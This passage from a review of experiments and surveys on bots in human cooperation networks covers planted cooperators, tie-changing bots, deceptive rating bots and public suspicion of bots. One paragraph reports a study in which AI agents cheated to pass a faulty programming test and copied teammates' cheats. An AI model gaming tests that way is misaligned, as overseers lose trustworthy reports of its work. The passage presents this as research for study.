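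Suri and Watts contrast this with coordination games, in which a player whose choice differs from a neighbour's has a clear reason to switch, and the switch gives the next neighbour the same reason. This fits the earlier finding that committed players tip a population more easily in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma.

The experiment showed that a cooperative bot benefited only its direct neighbours. It included no games with planted defectors in adjacent pairs, so it did not test whether the harm from a hostile bot would also be limited to direct neighbours.

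The result is also limited because all the games drew on the same panel of 152 people, some of whom played as many as 40 times. Suri and Watts found no sign that experienced players gave more or less than new ones, but the games were not independent samples of the public.

### Defection in fixed and changing networks

Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, studied groups of about 20 people, with no bots. Each player either cooperated, giving up 50 points per neighbour so that every neighbour received 100, or defected and gave up nothing. They found that defection spread between neighbours whether or not people could change their ties.

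Some groups had fixed ties. In others, the program selected 10% or 30% of all pairs after each round. One member of each selected pair learned what the other had just done and could form or break a tie between them.

Jordan and colleagues estimated how the odds of changing behaviour depended on the share of neighbours who had cooperated. Their pooled estimates can be applied to someone with five neighbours:

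| Change among the five neighbours | Behaviour it makes more likely | Change in the odds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cooperator becomes a defector | A cooperator starts defecting | Up 73% | A 20% chance becomes 30% |
| One defector becomes a cooperator | A defector starts cooperating | Up 28% | A 20% chance becomes 24% |

The spread of cooperation also depended on the stage of the game. In games where 30% of pairs had the chance to change their ties, Jordan and colleagues found no significant evidence that cooperation spread before round five. People were forming many new ties early in those games, so defectors had a reason to try cooperating to attract better neighbours, whatever their current ones did. Consistent with this explanation, people who had just gained more new neighbours paid less attention to their neighbours' behaviour.

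Defection spread throughout. Jordan and colleagues suggest that people want to retaliate against unfair treatment even when it costs them money, and that participants could retaliate immediately by defecting but had to wait for a chance to cut a tie.

These estimates suggest that bad behaviour spreads more readily than good, while Suri and Watts found equal responses to both. Differences in design could explain this. Suri and Watts let people adjust their contributions one point at a time, while Jordan's players had to cooperate fully or not at all. Jordan and colleagues also didn't control how the neighbours behaved. Two neighbours might both start defecting because a third had cheated them, which would look as if one had influenced the other. Suri and Watts ruled out that explanation by using planted players, so their evidence of cause is stronger.

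Defection spread in all three kinds of network, but total cooperation fell only where ties were fixed or slow to change. It stayed stable where 30% of pairs had a chance to change their ties. Being able to choose partners seems to have protected cooperation, even though it didn't stop people from reacting to defectors.

### Bots that offer to change ties

Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, used bots to influence those choices. They recruited 1,024 people for 64 groups of 16, with eight groups in each of eight conditions. Each group played 30 rounds without knowing when the game would end.

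Players started with $1.00. Cooperating cost 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents. A player had to cooperate with all neighbours or with none. After each round, the program chose about 5% of the pairs of people and let one member of each pair make or break a tie with the other. The member who chose knew whether the other had just cooperated.

In six of the conditions, 16 bots joined the 16 people, each connected to a different person. Each person therefore began with one bot neighbour and an average of 4.4 human neighbours. One set of bots played tit for tat, and all the others cooperated every round.

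Some bots also offered their human neighbour a chance to make or break a tie with another person, which the neighbour could refuse. These offers raised the share of pairs whose tie could change each round from 5% to 16%, whichever ties the bots chose.

| Bots in the group | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Offered changes to random ties | 67.2% | 68.1% |
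| Offered new ties to cooperators | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Offered to cut ties to defectors | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Bots that only cooperated, or only played tit for tat, did not materially change the decline in cooperation. In the table, cooperation rose significantly only with bots that offered to cut ties to defectors. Shirado and Christakis report that these bots worked even when players knew which neighbours were bots.

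The groups with these bots happened to start with the least cooperation, so some of their rise may have been a return towards the average starting rate of 68.2%. But such a return can't explain their final rate of 79.4%, which is more than twice the final rate without bots. With only eight groups per condition, the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Why control over ties mattered more than example

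Changing a cooperator's ties changes what they earn, while setting a good example usually doesn't. Suppose Ana cooperates and has five neighbours, three who cooperate and two who defect. The table shows her result for one round, in cents.

| Ana's ties | She pays | She receives | Her gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| She cuts one defector | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| She cuts both defectors | 15 | 30 | 15 |
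| Another defector links to her | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Another cooperator links to her | 30 | 40 | 10 |

Ana would still earn more in any single round by defecting. But if others can easily cut ties with her, defecting now may cost her the 10 cents each of them would have given her in later rounds. In the groups where bots offered to cut ties to defectors, cooperators formed clusters and gradually came to earn more than defectors.

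Introductions had the opposite effect because the bots made them for defectors as well as cooperators. A defector gained 10 cents a round from each new cooperative neighbour and paid nothing, while the cooperator paid 5 cents and got nothing back. The cooperator couldn't refuse the tie because one person could form it without the other's consent.

The players' choices fit this account. Shirado and Christakis estimated that people were more likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours did, but less likely when they had more neighbours in total. Cutting ties with a defector leaves a player with fewer neighbours but just as many cooperative ones.

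By contrast, a bot that always cooperates gives Ana 10 cents whatever she does. A tit-for-tat bot rewards her for cooperating, but it is only one of her neighbours. Players had 5.4 neighbours on average, so cooperating cost about 27 cents a round, while the bot's cooperation in return was worth only 10 cents.

The failure of these bots seems to contradict Suri and Watts, whose planted cooperators did raise contributions. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), a review, concludes that whether hidden cooperative bots succeed depends on the network of interactions. Likely reasons for the difference are that Suri and Watts let people give a little more instead of everything or nothing, kept ties fixed, and stopped after ten rounds. An effect as small as the one Suri and Watts found might also be hard to detect in eight groups. The number of bots per neighbourhood can't explain the difference,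 because people in both experiments began with about one bot among five neighbours.

The results with introductions suggest that an account could behave generously, without lying, and still undermine cooperation by connecting a community's most generous members to people who exploit them. Cooperation ended at 31.7% with introductions, far lower than when bots chose ties at random. It ended at 36.4% without bots, but the experiment doesn't show that introductions are worse than having no bots.

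### A single bot and a trained planner

Shirado and Christakis then tested whether one bot could be enough. In eight of the 64 groups, a single bot had five ties, about as many as an average person. It followed these rules:

- If a neighbour had defected, the bot left that neighbour and linked to a cooperator.
- If a neighbour had cooperated but was tied to a defector, it offered the neighbour a chance to cut that tie.
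- If a neighbour and everyone tied to that neighbour had cooperated, it offered an introduction to another cooperator.

Groups with this bot cooperated significantly more than groups without one. By the later rounds, more than half of the bot's actions were introductions, even though introductions had gone badly when bots used them from the start. The timing probably explains the difference, because this bot introduced only people who were already cooperating and connected to other cooperators. It also moved to the edge of the network as people built cooperative groups without its help.

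A later experiment casts some doubt on whether separating defectors from cooperators reliably increases cooperation. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) had 768 people, in 48 groups of 16, play a similar game for 15 rounds. A program called a planner, which was not itself a player, used information about the whole network to recommend ties to make or break.

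| How the planner chose ties | Groups | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended no changes | 11 | 42.8% |
| Recommended random changes | 13 | 57.0% |
| Separated defectors from cooperators, then linked cooperators | 11 | 61.2% |
| Used a strategy it had learned on simulated players | 13 | 77.7% |

Cooperation started at 69.5% on average. The rule that separated defectors slowed the decline but didn't prevent it, whereas a similar rule had clearly increased cooperation in the earlier experiment. Differences between the two rules and between the groups may partly explain the different results.

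The learned strategy was more forgiving. Early in the game, the planner often recommended ties between defectors and cooperators, and later it cut more of them. Defectors ended up in small neighbourhoods where almost everyone else cooperated. They never earned less on average than cooperators, so exclusion and lower pay can't be the only ways to change a defector's behaviour. Both experiments show that changing ties can raise cooperation well above what groups achieve on their own, but they support different ways of treating defectors.

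### Bots that leave honest or misleading ratings

People on large platforms often know other users only through the ratings those users leave. Bassanetti, Cezera and colleagues (2026) built a game around such ratings in *Stigmergic influence of simple bots on human cooperation in digital environments*. Stigmergic influence works through traces left in a shared environment, such as stars on a review site.

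Five players searched a grid of 225 cells, each with a hidden value between 0 and 99. In each of 20 rounds, each player opened three cells, learned their values and gave each cell between zero and five stars. Everyone could then see which cells had received the largest share of the stars, but not who had given them.

A player's score was the total value of the cells she opened, regardless of the ratings she gave. At the end of a session of about ten games, the best of the five players earned €20, the second €15 and the others €10 each. Honest ratings therefore helped her rivals, and she could send them to bad cells with misleading ratings without lowering her own score.

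Of the experiment's 185 participants, 70 played in 14 groups of five people. Each of the other 115 played with four bots but believed they were playing with the people in the same room. Honest bots gave better cells more stars, deceptive bots gave worse cells more stars, and neutral bots gave every cell the same number. Optimised bots kept returning to the best cells they had found and gave stars only to cells worth more than 50.

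| The other four players | Participants | Average human score, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Four honest bots | 10 | 0.56 |
| Four optimised bots | 20 | 0.48 |
| Four neutral bots | 30 | About 0.43 |
| Four people | 70 | 0.40 |
| Four deceptive bots | 10 | 0.31 |

People who played with four honest bots scored about 80% more than people who played with four deceptive ones. Another 45 people played with a mix of honest and deceptive bots, and their scores also rose with the number of honest ones.

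People became more deceptive as the number of honest bots increased. Bassanetti and colleagues interpret this as exploitation, because a player can use reliable ratings to find good cells while misleading everyone else. The result fits McNally and Jackson's model of deception.

When most bots were deceptive, people scored lower but gave more honest or neutral ratings. Conditional cooperation would predict that they would give more deceptive ones. Their motive may have been selfish rather than generous, because the stars also help a player find good cells again, and players who can't rely on other players' ratings have more reason to leave accurate ones for themselves.

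People who played with optimised bots were more likely to rate honestly than people in any other condition, so good behaviour by bots didn't always lead people to deceive. Bassanetti and colleagues tried to explain such differences between conditions with three cues: how well the stars matched the cells' values, how widely the stars were spread, and the player's rank. These cues accounted for 76% of the variation in behaviour between conditions. That is limited support for the explanation, because they fitted six parameters to ten conditions and didn't test the result on new ones.

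The samples are also small, with only ten people in each of the two most extreme conditions. The comparison with human-only groups is weaker still, because those groups played at a different laboratory eight months later and their average age was 20 instead of 26. The trend across different mixtures of bots is therefore better evidence than the gap between any one mixture and the human-only groups.

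### Hidden bots that share nothing

A selfish bot can make people more satisfied if it is in the right position in a network. In *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks*, Shirado, Hou and Jung (2023) studied 496 people in 120 networks. Each network connected five players in a line, and each player received 30 units a round that they could give to their neighbours but not keep. In some networks, one player was a hidden bot that gave nothing.

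When this bot was in the middle, people's average satisfaction rose by about half a point on a seven-level scale. The bot's neighbours had an incentive to turn to the players at the ends of the line, who would otherwise have had to compete with the middle player for those neighbours' units. When the bot was second in line, satisfaction fell by about half a point. The end player next to the bot had nobody else to exchange with.

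Both results only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Shirado and colleagues used one-sided tests, which make that threshold easier to reach. The game also isn't a true social dilemma, because players who gave lost nothing they could have kept. It does show why counting hostile bots may be a poor way to measure harm, since a bot that drives people towards better partners does less damage than one that cuts somebody off.

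### Networks made up of AI agents

Bad behaviour can also spread in groups made up only of machines. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking a rule against cheating. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where no work was marked as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating in these networks from 30% to 12% after three rounds. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments did not involve people or false news, and they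 were not social dilemmas, because an agent that cheated took nothing from its teammates. The agents may also have copied a working method rather than a norm, which would explain why many copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected.

### From small paid games to large platforms

Hidden players clearly changed how people behaved in these games, but the size of the effects is hard to carry over to a platform.

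In the games run by Suri and Watts and by Shirado and Christakis, about one in five of a person's neighbours was a bot. For someone with 200 online contacts, the same share would be 40 bots. If Jordan's pooled estimate held at that scale, replacing one cooperative contact in 200 with a defector would raise the odds of switching to defection by only 1.4%, compared with 73% for replacing one neighbour in five. A few bots could still have a larger effect if they posted so often, or a platform promoted them so heavily, that their posts made up much of what the person saw.

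Players in the public goods games also knew more about each other than platform users do, because at the end of each round they saw exactly what every neighbour had done. Platform users mostly see posts, few of which show whether someone gave anything up to help another person. A hostile account can therefore lie about its own behaviour or other people's, which the bots in these games couldn't do. But users can block an account whenever they like, while most players had to wait for the program to offer them a change of connections.

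Low pay is probably a smaller problem. Suri and Watts found similar contributions whether they paid 1 cent or half a cent per point. Contributions in their small online groups also closely matched those in an earlier laboratory experiment. But a game that lasts about 25 minutes can't show what happens when people have known each other for years, or when a campaign continues for months.

Very few of these experiments used hostile bots. Suri and Watts ran 17 games with planted defectors, and 55 people in the rating game faced at least one deceptive bot. Shirado, Hou and Jung's stingy bots withheld resources but did not deceive anyone about what they gave. All the bots in the 2020 network experiment cooperated or reciprocated. The partisan bots in Stewart's voting game also count as hostile, but that study is outside this group.

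The hostile bots in these experiments all followed simple scripts. None smeared a cooperator, posed as several independent people or changed tactics when players caught on. None of the experiments put bots that always defect into a network where people could cut ties, and the existing results support opposite predictions about what would happen. People might isolate the bots and keep cooperating, or they might retaliate by defecting against everyone before they get a chance to cut their ties to the bots.

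## Experiments and surveys on known and suspected bots

Most of the bots in the experiments above hid what they were. When people know that another player is a machine, they often share less with it, and they also judge other people less harshly for refusing to help it. Someone who mistakes a person for a bot may treat that person like a machine. The experiments below measure cooperation and trust, and the surveys measure what people believe about bots, but none of them measures how far falsehoods spread.

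### A game of helping, punishing and trusting

*Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 7,917 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The studies used a game with four roles, including a Helper and a Punisher, who start with money, and a Beneficiary, who starts with none. The Helper either splits his money equally with the Beneficiary or keeps it all. If he keeps it, the Punisher can give up a quarter of her own money to make him lose half of his.

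A fourth player, the Trustor, then learns what the Helper or the Punisher did and decides how much of her money to send that player. The experimenters triple whatever she sends, and the recipient chooses how much to return.

Trustors were always people, but a bot could take any of the other roles. Participants could see on screen whether each player was a "Bot" or an "MTurk worker". The researchers measured trust as the percentage of her money that a Trustor sent, and based the trust gain on the same measure.

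Bots have no use for money, so participants could find the game meaningless. In the first study, 299 people therefore gave their views on what bots want. They disagreed that bots feel a desire for money, for likes on Twitter or to avoid a ban on Wikipedia, but agreed that bots behave as if they did.

### What changes when a bot needs help

In the second study, 3,761 people played for real money. Sharing and punishing both fell when the Beneficiary was a bot.

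| | Beneficiary is a person | Beneficiary is a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers who shared | 86% | 59% |
| Trust in a Helper who shared | 68% | 63% |
| Trust in a Helper who refused | 14% | 27% |
| Trust gain from sharing | 54 points | 36 points |
| Punishers who punished a refusal | 48% | 27% |
| Trust gain from punishing | 21 points | 5 points |

Every difference in the table was statistically significant except the one between 68% and 63%. Sharing with a bot earned a person about as much trust as sharing with another person. The trust gain from sharing shrank with bots mostly because Trustors forgave people who refused to share with one.

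Much less changed when the bot was the one helping or punishing. A bot that shared with a person earned a trust gain of 45 points, compared with 54 for a human Helper, and that difference was significant. The other three comparisons were not:

- Punishers punished 42% of refusals by bots and 48% of refusals by people.
- People who punished a bot for refusing gained 19 points of trust, compared with 21 for punishing a person.
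- Bots that punished a person for refusing also gained 19 points, compared with 21 for human Punishers.

Each group had about 300 people, so these results don't rule out modest differences. But they contradict the claim in the paper's introduction and discussion that people earn less trust when they punish bots. Most of the trust gained by punishing disappeared when the victim was a bot, but not when the offender was. A bot that enforces a community's rules may therefore earn nearly as much trust as a human moderator, even if few members would do the bot a favour.

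### How the differences reinforce one another

Suppose the Helper has 100 points, the Trustor has 40, and the Helper returns half of what he receives. Sharing takes 50 points from the Helper, but he avoids the risk of a 50-point fine and receives more from the Trustor.

| Beneficiary | Points given up | Expected fine avoided | Extra kept from the Trustor | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 50 | 24.0 | 32.4 | 56.4 |
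| A bot | 50 | 13.5 | 21.6 | 35.1 |

With these invented stakes, a selfish Helper should share with a person but not with a bot. If the Trustor had more money, the Helper would gain from sharing with either, but would gain less with a bot.

Punishers face a similar change. A Punisher with 100 points gives up 25 to punish. On the same assumptions, she gets back 12.6 points in extra trust if the victim was a person, but only 3 if it was a bot. Because she has less reason to punish, Helpers have less to fear and more of them refuse to help.

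Makovi and colleagues suggest such a cascade, but they didn't vary the risk of punishment and the trust gain separately to see whether each changes sharing. Participants' stated reasons support only part of it. Helpers paired with a bot were slightly less likely to mention impressing the Trustor (30%, compared with 35%), and no less likely to mention fear of punishment. Appeals to morality or other principles changed most, falling from 47% to 21%. Many people probably kept their money because they felt they owed a bot nothing, whatever the effect on their reputation.

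They may have been right, since refusing to share hurts nobody if no person receives the bot's money. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) reviewed the instructions in more than 160 studies of cooperation with machines and found that the studies differed drastically in what happened to the machine's earnings and what participants heard about it. In their own experiment with 1,198 people, participants were considerably more generous and reciprocal towards a machine when they knew that a person would receive its earnings. A fundraising bot run by a charity might therefore fare better than we would expect from the 59% figure.

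### Telling people what others approve of

In Makovi's third study, 2,514 people guessed how many others thought that Helpers ought to share, or that Punishers ought to punish. Participants earned a bonus for guessing correctly, but on the whole they guessed too low. Santos's model includes a similar error, called under-trust, in which people misjudge how many others cooperate rather than how many approve of cooperating.

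People who believed in a stronger consensus also reported a larger trust gain in a hypothetical version of the game. After adjusting for other beliefs and background, each 10-point increase in perceived consensus on sharing was associated with about 2.6 more points of trust gain, compared with 1.1 for punishing. These are correlations, and the full models explained less than 7% of the variation in trust gains.

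Two further studies tested whether information about the consensus could change behaviour.

| | Study 4 | Study 5 |
|---|---|---|
| What Trustors learned | 93% of people in an earlier study said Helpers should share | A majority said so |
| Compared with | The same people's choices about a year earlier | Other people, who learned nothing |
| Trust gain of a bot that shared with a person | Rose from 44 to 55 points | No significant change |
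| Trust gain of a person who shared with a bot | No significant change | Rose from 37 to 46 points |

The two studies had different results on whom the information helps. When Makovi and colleagues combined them, the evidence favoured a benefit for people who shared with bots, but the effect for bots that shared could have been zero.

Both analyses also excluded participants who didn't believe the message (37% in Study 4 and 22% in Study 5). People who believe such a message may respond more to norms in general. Study 5 seems to have compared the believers with everyone in the other group, which could account for some of the rise. Accurate information about what others approve of looks like a promising remedy, but a platform shouldn't count on it to raise trust by ten points.

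### When players learn that their opponents are bots

Labelling opponents as bots made almost no difference in a much larger comparison. In *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*, Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani (2025) had 1,997 people in the UK each play 11 rounds against 20 scripted bots. The instructions called the opponents "Bots" for half the participants and "Players" for the rest.

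A participant who cooperated earned 6 points from each cooperating bot and 4 from each defecting bot. A participant who defected earned 10 points from each cooperating bot and none from each defecting bot. The better choice was therefore always the one that fewer bots made.

| Bots cooperating | Earned by cooperating | Earned by defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 84 | 20 |
| 10 of 20 | 100 | 100 |
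| 18 of 20 | 116 | 180 |

The bots gradually moved from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating. When the bots were evenly split, 63.9% of participants cooperated. When 18 bots cooperated, 51.7% of participants still did, although defecting then earned far more. Cooperation differed by only about one percentage point between people who knew they faced bots and people who didn't. The experiment was large enough to reliably detect a ten-point difference.

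The label didn't change what participants chose, but they had noticed it, because it changed their answers about how their opponents had played. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether informed participants were more or less likely to say that the bots followed the majority.

Verginer and colleagues also report that 30% of participants followed the majority at their own expense, and conclude that bots could manipulate people even when marked as bots. The 30% figure is weak evidence for this conclusion because it includes anyone who cooperated more often after the bots' majority switched than before. Someone who decided whether to cooperate by tossing a coin, in five rounds before the switch and five after, would meet that definition 38% of the time. The comparison between labelled and unlabelled opponents doesn't depend on this classification.

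The results probably differ from Makovi's because participants faced a different kind of choice. Makovi's Helpers decided whether to give money to one recipient while others watched. Verginer's participants were trying to earn the most from a crowd, under rules the researchers had deliberately made hard to follow, and nobody was judging them. A label may matter more when people are deciding what they owe someone than when they are using a crowd as a guide.

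### Disclosure in other experiments

People usually cooperate less with a partner they know is artificial, but this "machine penalty" can depend on how the machine behaves. In each of ten rounds in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, participants exchanged messages with a new partner and then chose whether to cooperate. When they knew that the partner was a machine, they cooperated as much with agents designed to be fair as they did with people. They cooperated less with selfish agents and with agents that always cooperated.

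In a preregistered experiment with 3,552 people, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that fairness, trust, trustworthiness, cooperation and coordination all fell when language models were used in two-player games (*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*).

Shirado, Hou and Jung repeated part of their sharing experiment with labelled bots, using another 128 people in 32 networks. They found no significant difference in wealth or satisfaction, but their samples were small and the game wasn't a true social dilemma.

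In an early field experiment, *People are Strange when you're a Stranger* (2014), a bot became popular on a social network by repeating one simple social activity, then suggested new friends to users. Users who were more aware of the bot were more inclined to follow its suggestions. They may have been more active or curious to begin with, so this doesn't show that awareness increased the bot's influence.

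### Honesty about bots and cooperation with them

If people cooperate less with known bots, the operator of a helpful bot has a reason to hide that it is a bot. Suppose a community adds a bot that asks members to share useful information. By Makovi's figures, 86% might help if they thought it was a person and 59% if they knew it was a bot, so hiding this would seem to add 27 helpers per hundred members.

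But those people would be giving under a false belief, and some of them would have refused if they had known. Concealment gets the operator more cooperation, but it also harms people outside the exchange. When labels are reliable, members can assume that an unlabeled account belongs to a person. Once they learn that helpful bots also go unlabeled, they can no longer assume this, and real people who ask for help have to overcome their doubt.

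Disclosure harms some bots' effectiveness less than others'. The fair agents above got as much cooperation as people did without hiding what they were, and Shirado and Christakis's bots that offered to cut ties to defectors worked even when players could see which neighbours were bots. Bots that need people to give to them have the most to gain from hiding, and bots that reorganise a group or enforce its rules seem to have less to gain. An operator who believes that disclosure would ruin a bot's usefulness should test this before concealing what the bot is.

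### How many bots people think there are

Outside the laboratory, few accounts are reliably labeled as bot or human. According to *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (2024), about two thirds of Americans had heard of bots and 80% believed that people use them maliciously. Yet many people are not confident that they can identify one, according to *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (2019).

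In *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, a paper from Indiana University, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023) asked 964 people about bots before and after a recognition task. Participants labelled each of 20 Twitter profiles, half of them bot-like, as human or bot, and never learned whether they were right. The Ukrainian outlet Texty reported on the paper in October 2026 in *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* ("Why people see bots where there are none").

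| Average answer | Before the task | After the task |
|---|---|---|
| Share of social media accounts that are bots | 31.9% | 37.8% |
| Confidence in recognising bots (1–7) | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Influence of bots on me (1–5) | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Influence of bots on the average user (1–5) | 3.1 | 3.5 |

Even the first estimate was well above the available figures for Twitter. The company put spam or false accounts at 5%, Elon Musk claimed 20% during his dispute with it, and a 2017 scholarly estimate put automated accounts at 9–15%. These figures are based on different definitions, and the survey asked about social media in general, so the size of the error is uncertain, but most people probably guessed too high.

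The rise in participants' estimates after the task is harder to interpret. The researchers chose a set of profiles in which half were bots, so participants who generalised from it would raise their estimates. The study also had no control group that answered the questions twice without doing the task, and Yan and colleagues accept that repeated questioning could explain some of the change.

Participants thought that bots influenced other people more than themselves, a pattern psychologists call third-person perception. If the participants were typical users, their average ratings for themselves and for others couldn't both be right. But they were Mechanical Turk workers, who tend to be more used to digital media than the public, so they may have been partly correct. The gap between the two ratings grew only slightly after the task, from about 1.1 to 1.2 points.

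The fall in confidence may have been an improvement, because bots are hard to recognise and people who learn this should be slower to accuse anyone of being one. Confidence before the task explained less than 1% of the variation in how accurately people spotted bots, and confidence afterwards had no significant relationship with accuracy. People whose confidence rose during the task did slightly worse than others.

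Support for the strictest limits on bots rose from 27.1% to 38.6% in the larger of the two experiments. Increases in support were associated with falling confidence and a growing belief that bots influence others, but not with higher estimates of the number of bots. Yan and colleagues warn that campaigns to raise awareness of bots could worsen a culture of distrust. That is plausible, but they didn't ask participants how much they trusted other users or give them a chance to cooperate.

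### Whom people suspect

Survey questions are about bots in the abstract. In *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, Elmas (2026) studied what people did when they wondered whether a particular account was a bot. The study used logs from Botometer, a public tool developed at Indiana University that scored Twitter accounts from 0 to 1 on how automated they looked. After Elmas removed bulk queries, the logs contained about 1.2 million checks of 834,749 accounts between September 2020 and June 2023.

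Only 16.5% of the accounts people checked scored 0.8 or more, which users of the tool conventionally read as bot-like. Another 31.5% scored 0.2 or less, which suggests a human, and the remaining 52% had ambiguous scores in between.

People seldom used Botometer to check accounts that fit the popular image of a bot. The typical checked account was almost four years old, about twice the age of the typical account in the comparison sample, and had 591 followers instead of 154. Automatically generated names ending in long strings of digits were barely more common among checked accounts than in the comparison sample. Accounts that posted about politics, cryptocurrency or promotions were heavily over-represented, while fan accounts were under-represented, even though many fan accounts post repetitively and in large volumes. One possible explanation is that people suspect accounts for what they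 advocate. Another is that Botometer's mostly English-speaking users rarely came across the fan accounts, many of which post for a worldwide audience.

Suspicion was more accurate when several people suspected the same account. Elmas identified 801 accounts that at least five requesters had checked on the same day. Of these, 28.3% scored as bot-like. As of August 2026, 22.3% were suspended, compared with an estimated 12.9% of all checked accounts. The difference in suspensions remained after Elmas adjusted for bot score, followers and political content.

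Accounts that mostly argued in replies had a median score of 0.48 on the days when they drew this collective attention, the lowest of any type. Accounts that mostly reposted had a median of 0.67. People who wonder whether a combative stranger is a bot are probably often arguing with a person.

A Botometer score doesn't prove whether an account is a bot, since the tool misclassifies some accounts and a bot that writes fluent replies may look human. Checking an account also doesn't show that the person believed it was a bot. Some people may have used the tool to reassure themselves, and anyone who was already certain had no need to check.

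### The bots that seemed to disappear

In October 2026, many people became convinced they could notice the absence of bots after Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex. Automated traffic from the company's network fell to about 0.4% of its recent peak, according to *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence* (Allnutt, 2026). President Zelenskyy said social media now had less hate and division because there were fewer bots.

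The traffic came mostly from web crawlers, not social bots. Facciani (2026), in *The Russian Bots Didn't Disappear. So Why Did the Internet Feel Nicer?*, reports that researchers who looked at the platforms themselves found no clear drop in the political conversations that had supposedly gone quiet. A widely shared graphic showing a 56% fall in activity about the German party AfD was AI-generated. Because platforms have restricted access to data, researchers can't rule out a smaller decline in hostile replies.

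DiResta (2026) points out in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* that much of the apparent support came from how social media felt to people. In *Russian bots and influence operations 'weren't disrupted by Ukraine strikes'*, experts told Combs (2026) that people had begun to "see what they wanted to see" in the data. But their feeds may really have changed. Facciani reports a suggestion that users engaged with cheerful posts about the missing bots, and that the platforms' algorithms then showed them more of them. Threads also changed its algorithm around the same time.

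If so, a false belief about bots made people's experience of each other more pleasant for a while. The episode doesn't show whether they also helped each other more, but it suggests that people blame bots for a lot of hostility that comes from other people or from what an algorithm selects.

### Calling a person a bot

Believing that opponents are bots gives people a convenient reason not to answer their arguments. Yan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people dismissed accounts with opposing political views as bots. Elmas cites a 2024 study by Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner of public accusations on Twitter, which found that people increasingly used the word "bot" to discredit and dehumanise others in political discussions.

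Prominent people can direct suspicion of being bots at a whole group. In October 2022, Musk asked his Twitter followers to vote on a peace proposal for Ukraine and blamed a "bot attack" when the vote went against him. Later that month, Botometer users concentrated their checks on a cluster of Ukrainian- and Russian-language political accounts, including that of Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president. Elmas connects the two events, but the timing alone can't show that Musk's remark caused the checks.

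Finding fake accounts on one side of an argument is a good reason to discount those accounts, but not the real people who agree with them. In 2026, X blamed Chinese bots for public opposition to data centres in the United States. The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked* describes a real operation, which OpenAI had identified in June. But Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, said he had frozen construction in the state because of what his constituents told him, not because of anything from China.

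If people treat suspected bots as Makovi's players treated known ones, a person falsely accused of being a bot will get less help, and those who refuse to help will lose less trust. Smears have a similar effect under the stern-judging norm described earlier.

### Caution, blanket distrust and cooperation between people

Caution is justified when it is based on evidence about an account, rather than on disagreement with its views or equal distrust of everyone. Botometer users who labelled accounts as bots or partly automated often cited posting rates, repeated content or several accounts acting together. Tools that examine one account at a time miss some of these signs.

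None of these studies shows that suspecting bots makes people cooperate less with each other. The closest evidence concerns machines that people knew about. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, participants played first with a programmed partner, which they believed was either a bot or a person, and later with other people. Compared with a partner that chose at random, the odds that participants cooperated in the first phase were about 2.5 times as high with one that played tit for tat and about half as high with one that always defected. The study reports that the effects of playing with a bot spilled over into play between people. That would be a third-order effect in Tsvetkova's scheme, but it was caused by the bot's behavior rather than by doubt about who is real.

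Suspicion of bots might make people share less with strangers. In Makovi's game, people shared with 86% of those they knew to be human and 59% of known bots. If people weight these rates by the chance that a stranger is a bot, the share of strangers they share with would fall roughly in proportion to that chance, from 86% towards 59%.

| Believed share of bots | Source of the figure | Sharing with a stranger |
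|---|---|---|
| 0% | Every account is known to be human | 86% |
| 12% | Middle of the 2017 estimate for Twitter | 83% |
| 32% | Yan's participants before the task | 77% |
| 38% | Yan's participants after the task | 76% |
| 100% | Blanket distrust | 59% |

On these assumptions, an accurate belief about bots would reduce sharing by about three points, and the typical exaggerated belief would reduce it by nine or ten. The recognition task would account for less than two points. Real people may not weigh probabilities this way. Some might trust a stranger until they had strong evidence that it was a bot, so moderate suspicion would do almost no harm. Others might refuse to share with anyone they couldn't verify as human. An experimenter could test this by forming groups of only people, telling some groups that one member might be a bot, and comparing how much members of each group give each other.

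## Experiments that expose people to false content and fake endorsement

Even a bot that nobody suspects can do harm by leading people to believe false things or doubt true ones. Researchers test this by showing false stories or misleading comments to randomly chosen people and comparing their responses with those of people who saw something else. Nearly all of these experiments measure belief, trust in news, or what people say they would share or do. The few that measure cooperation mostly concern fake reputations and identities, not false news.

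### Bots that argue against the truth

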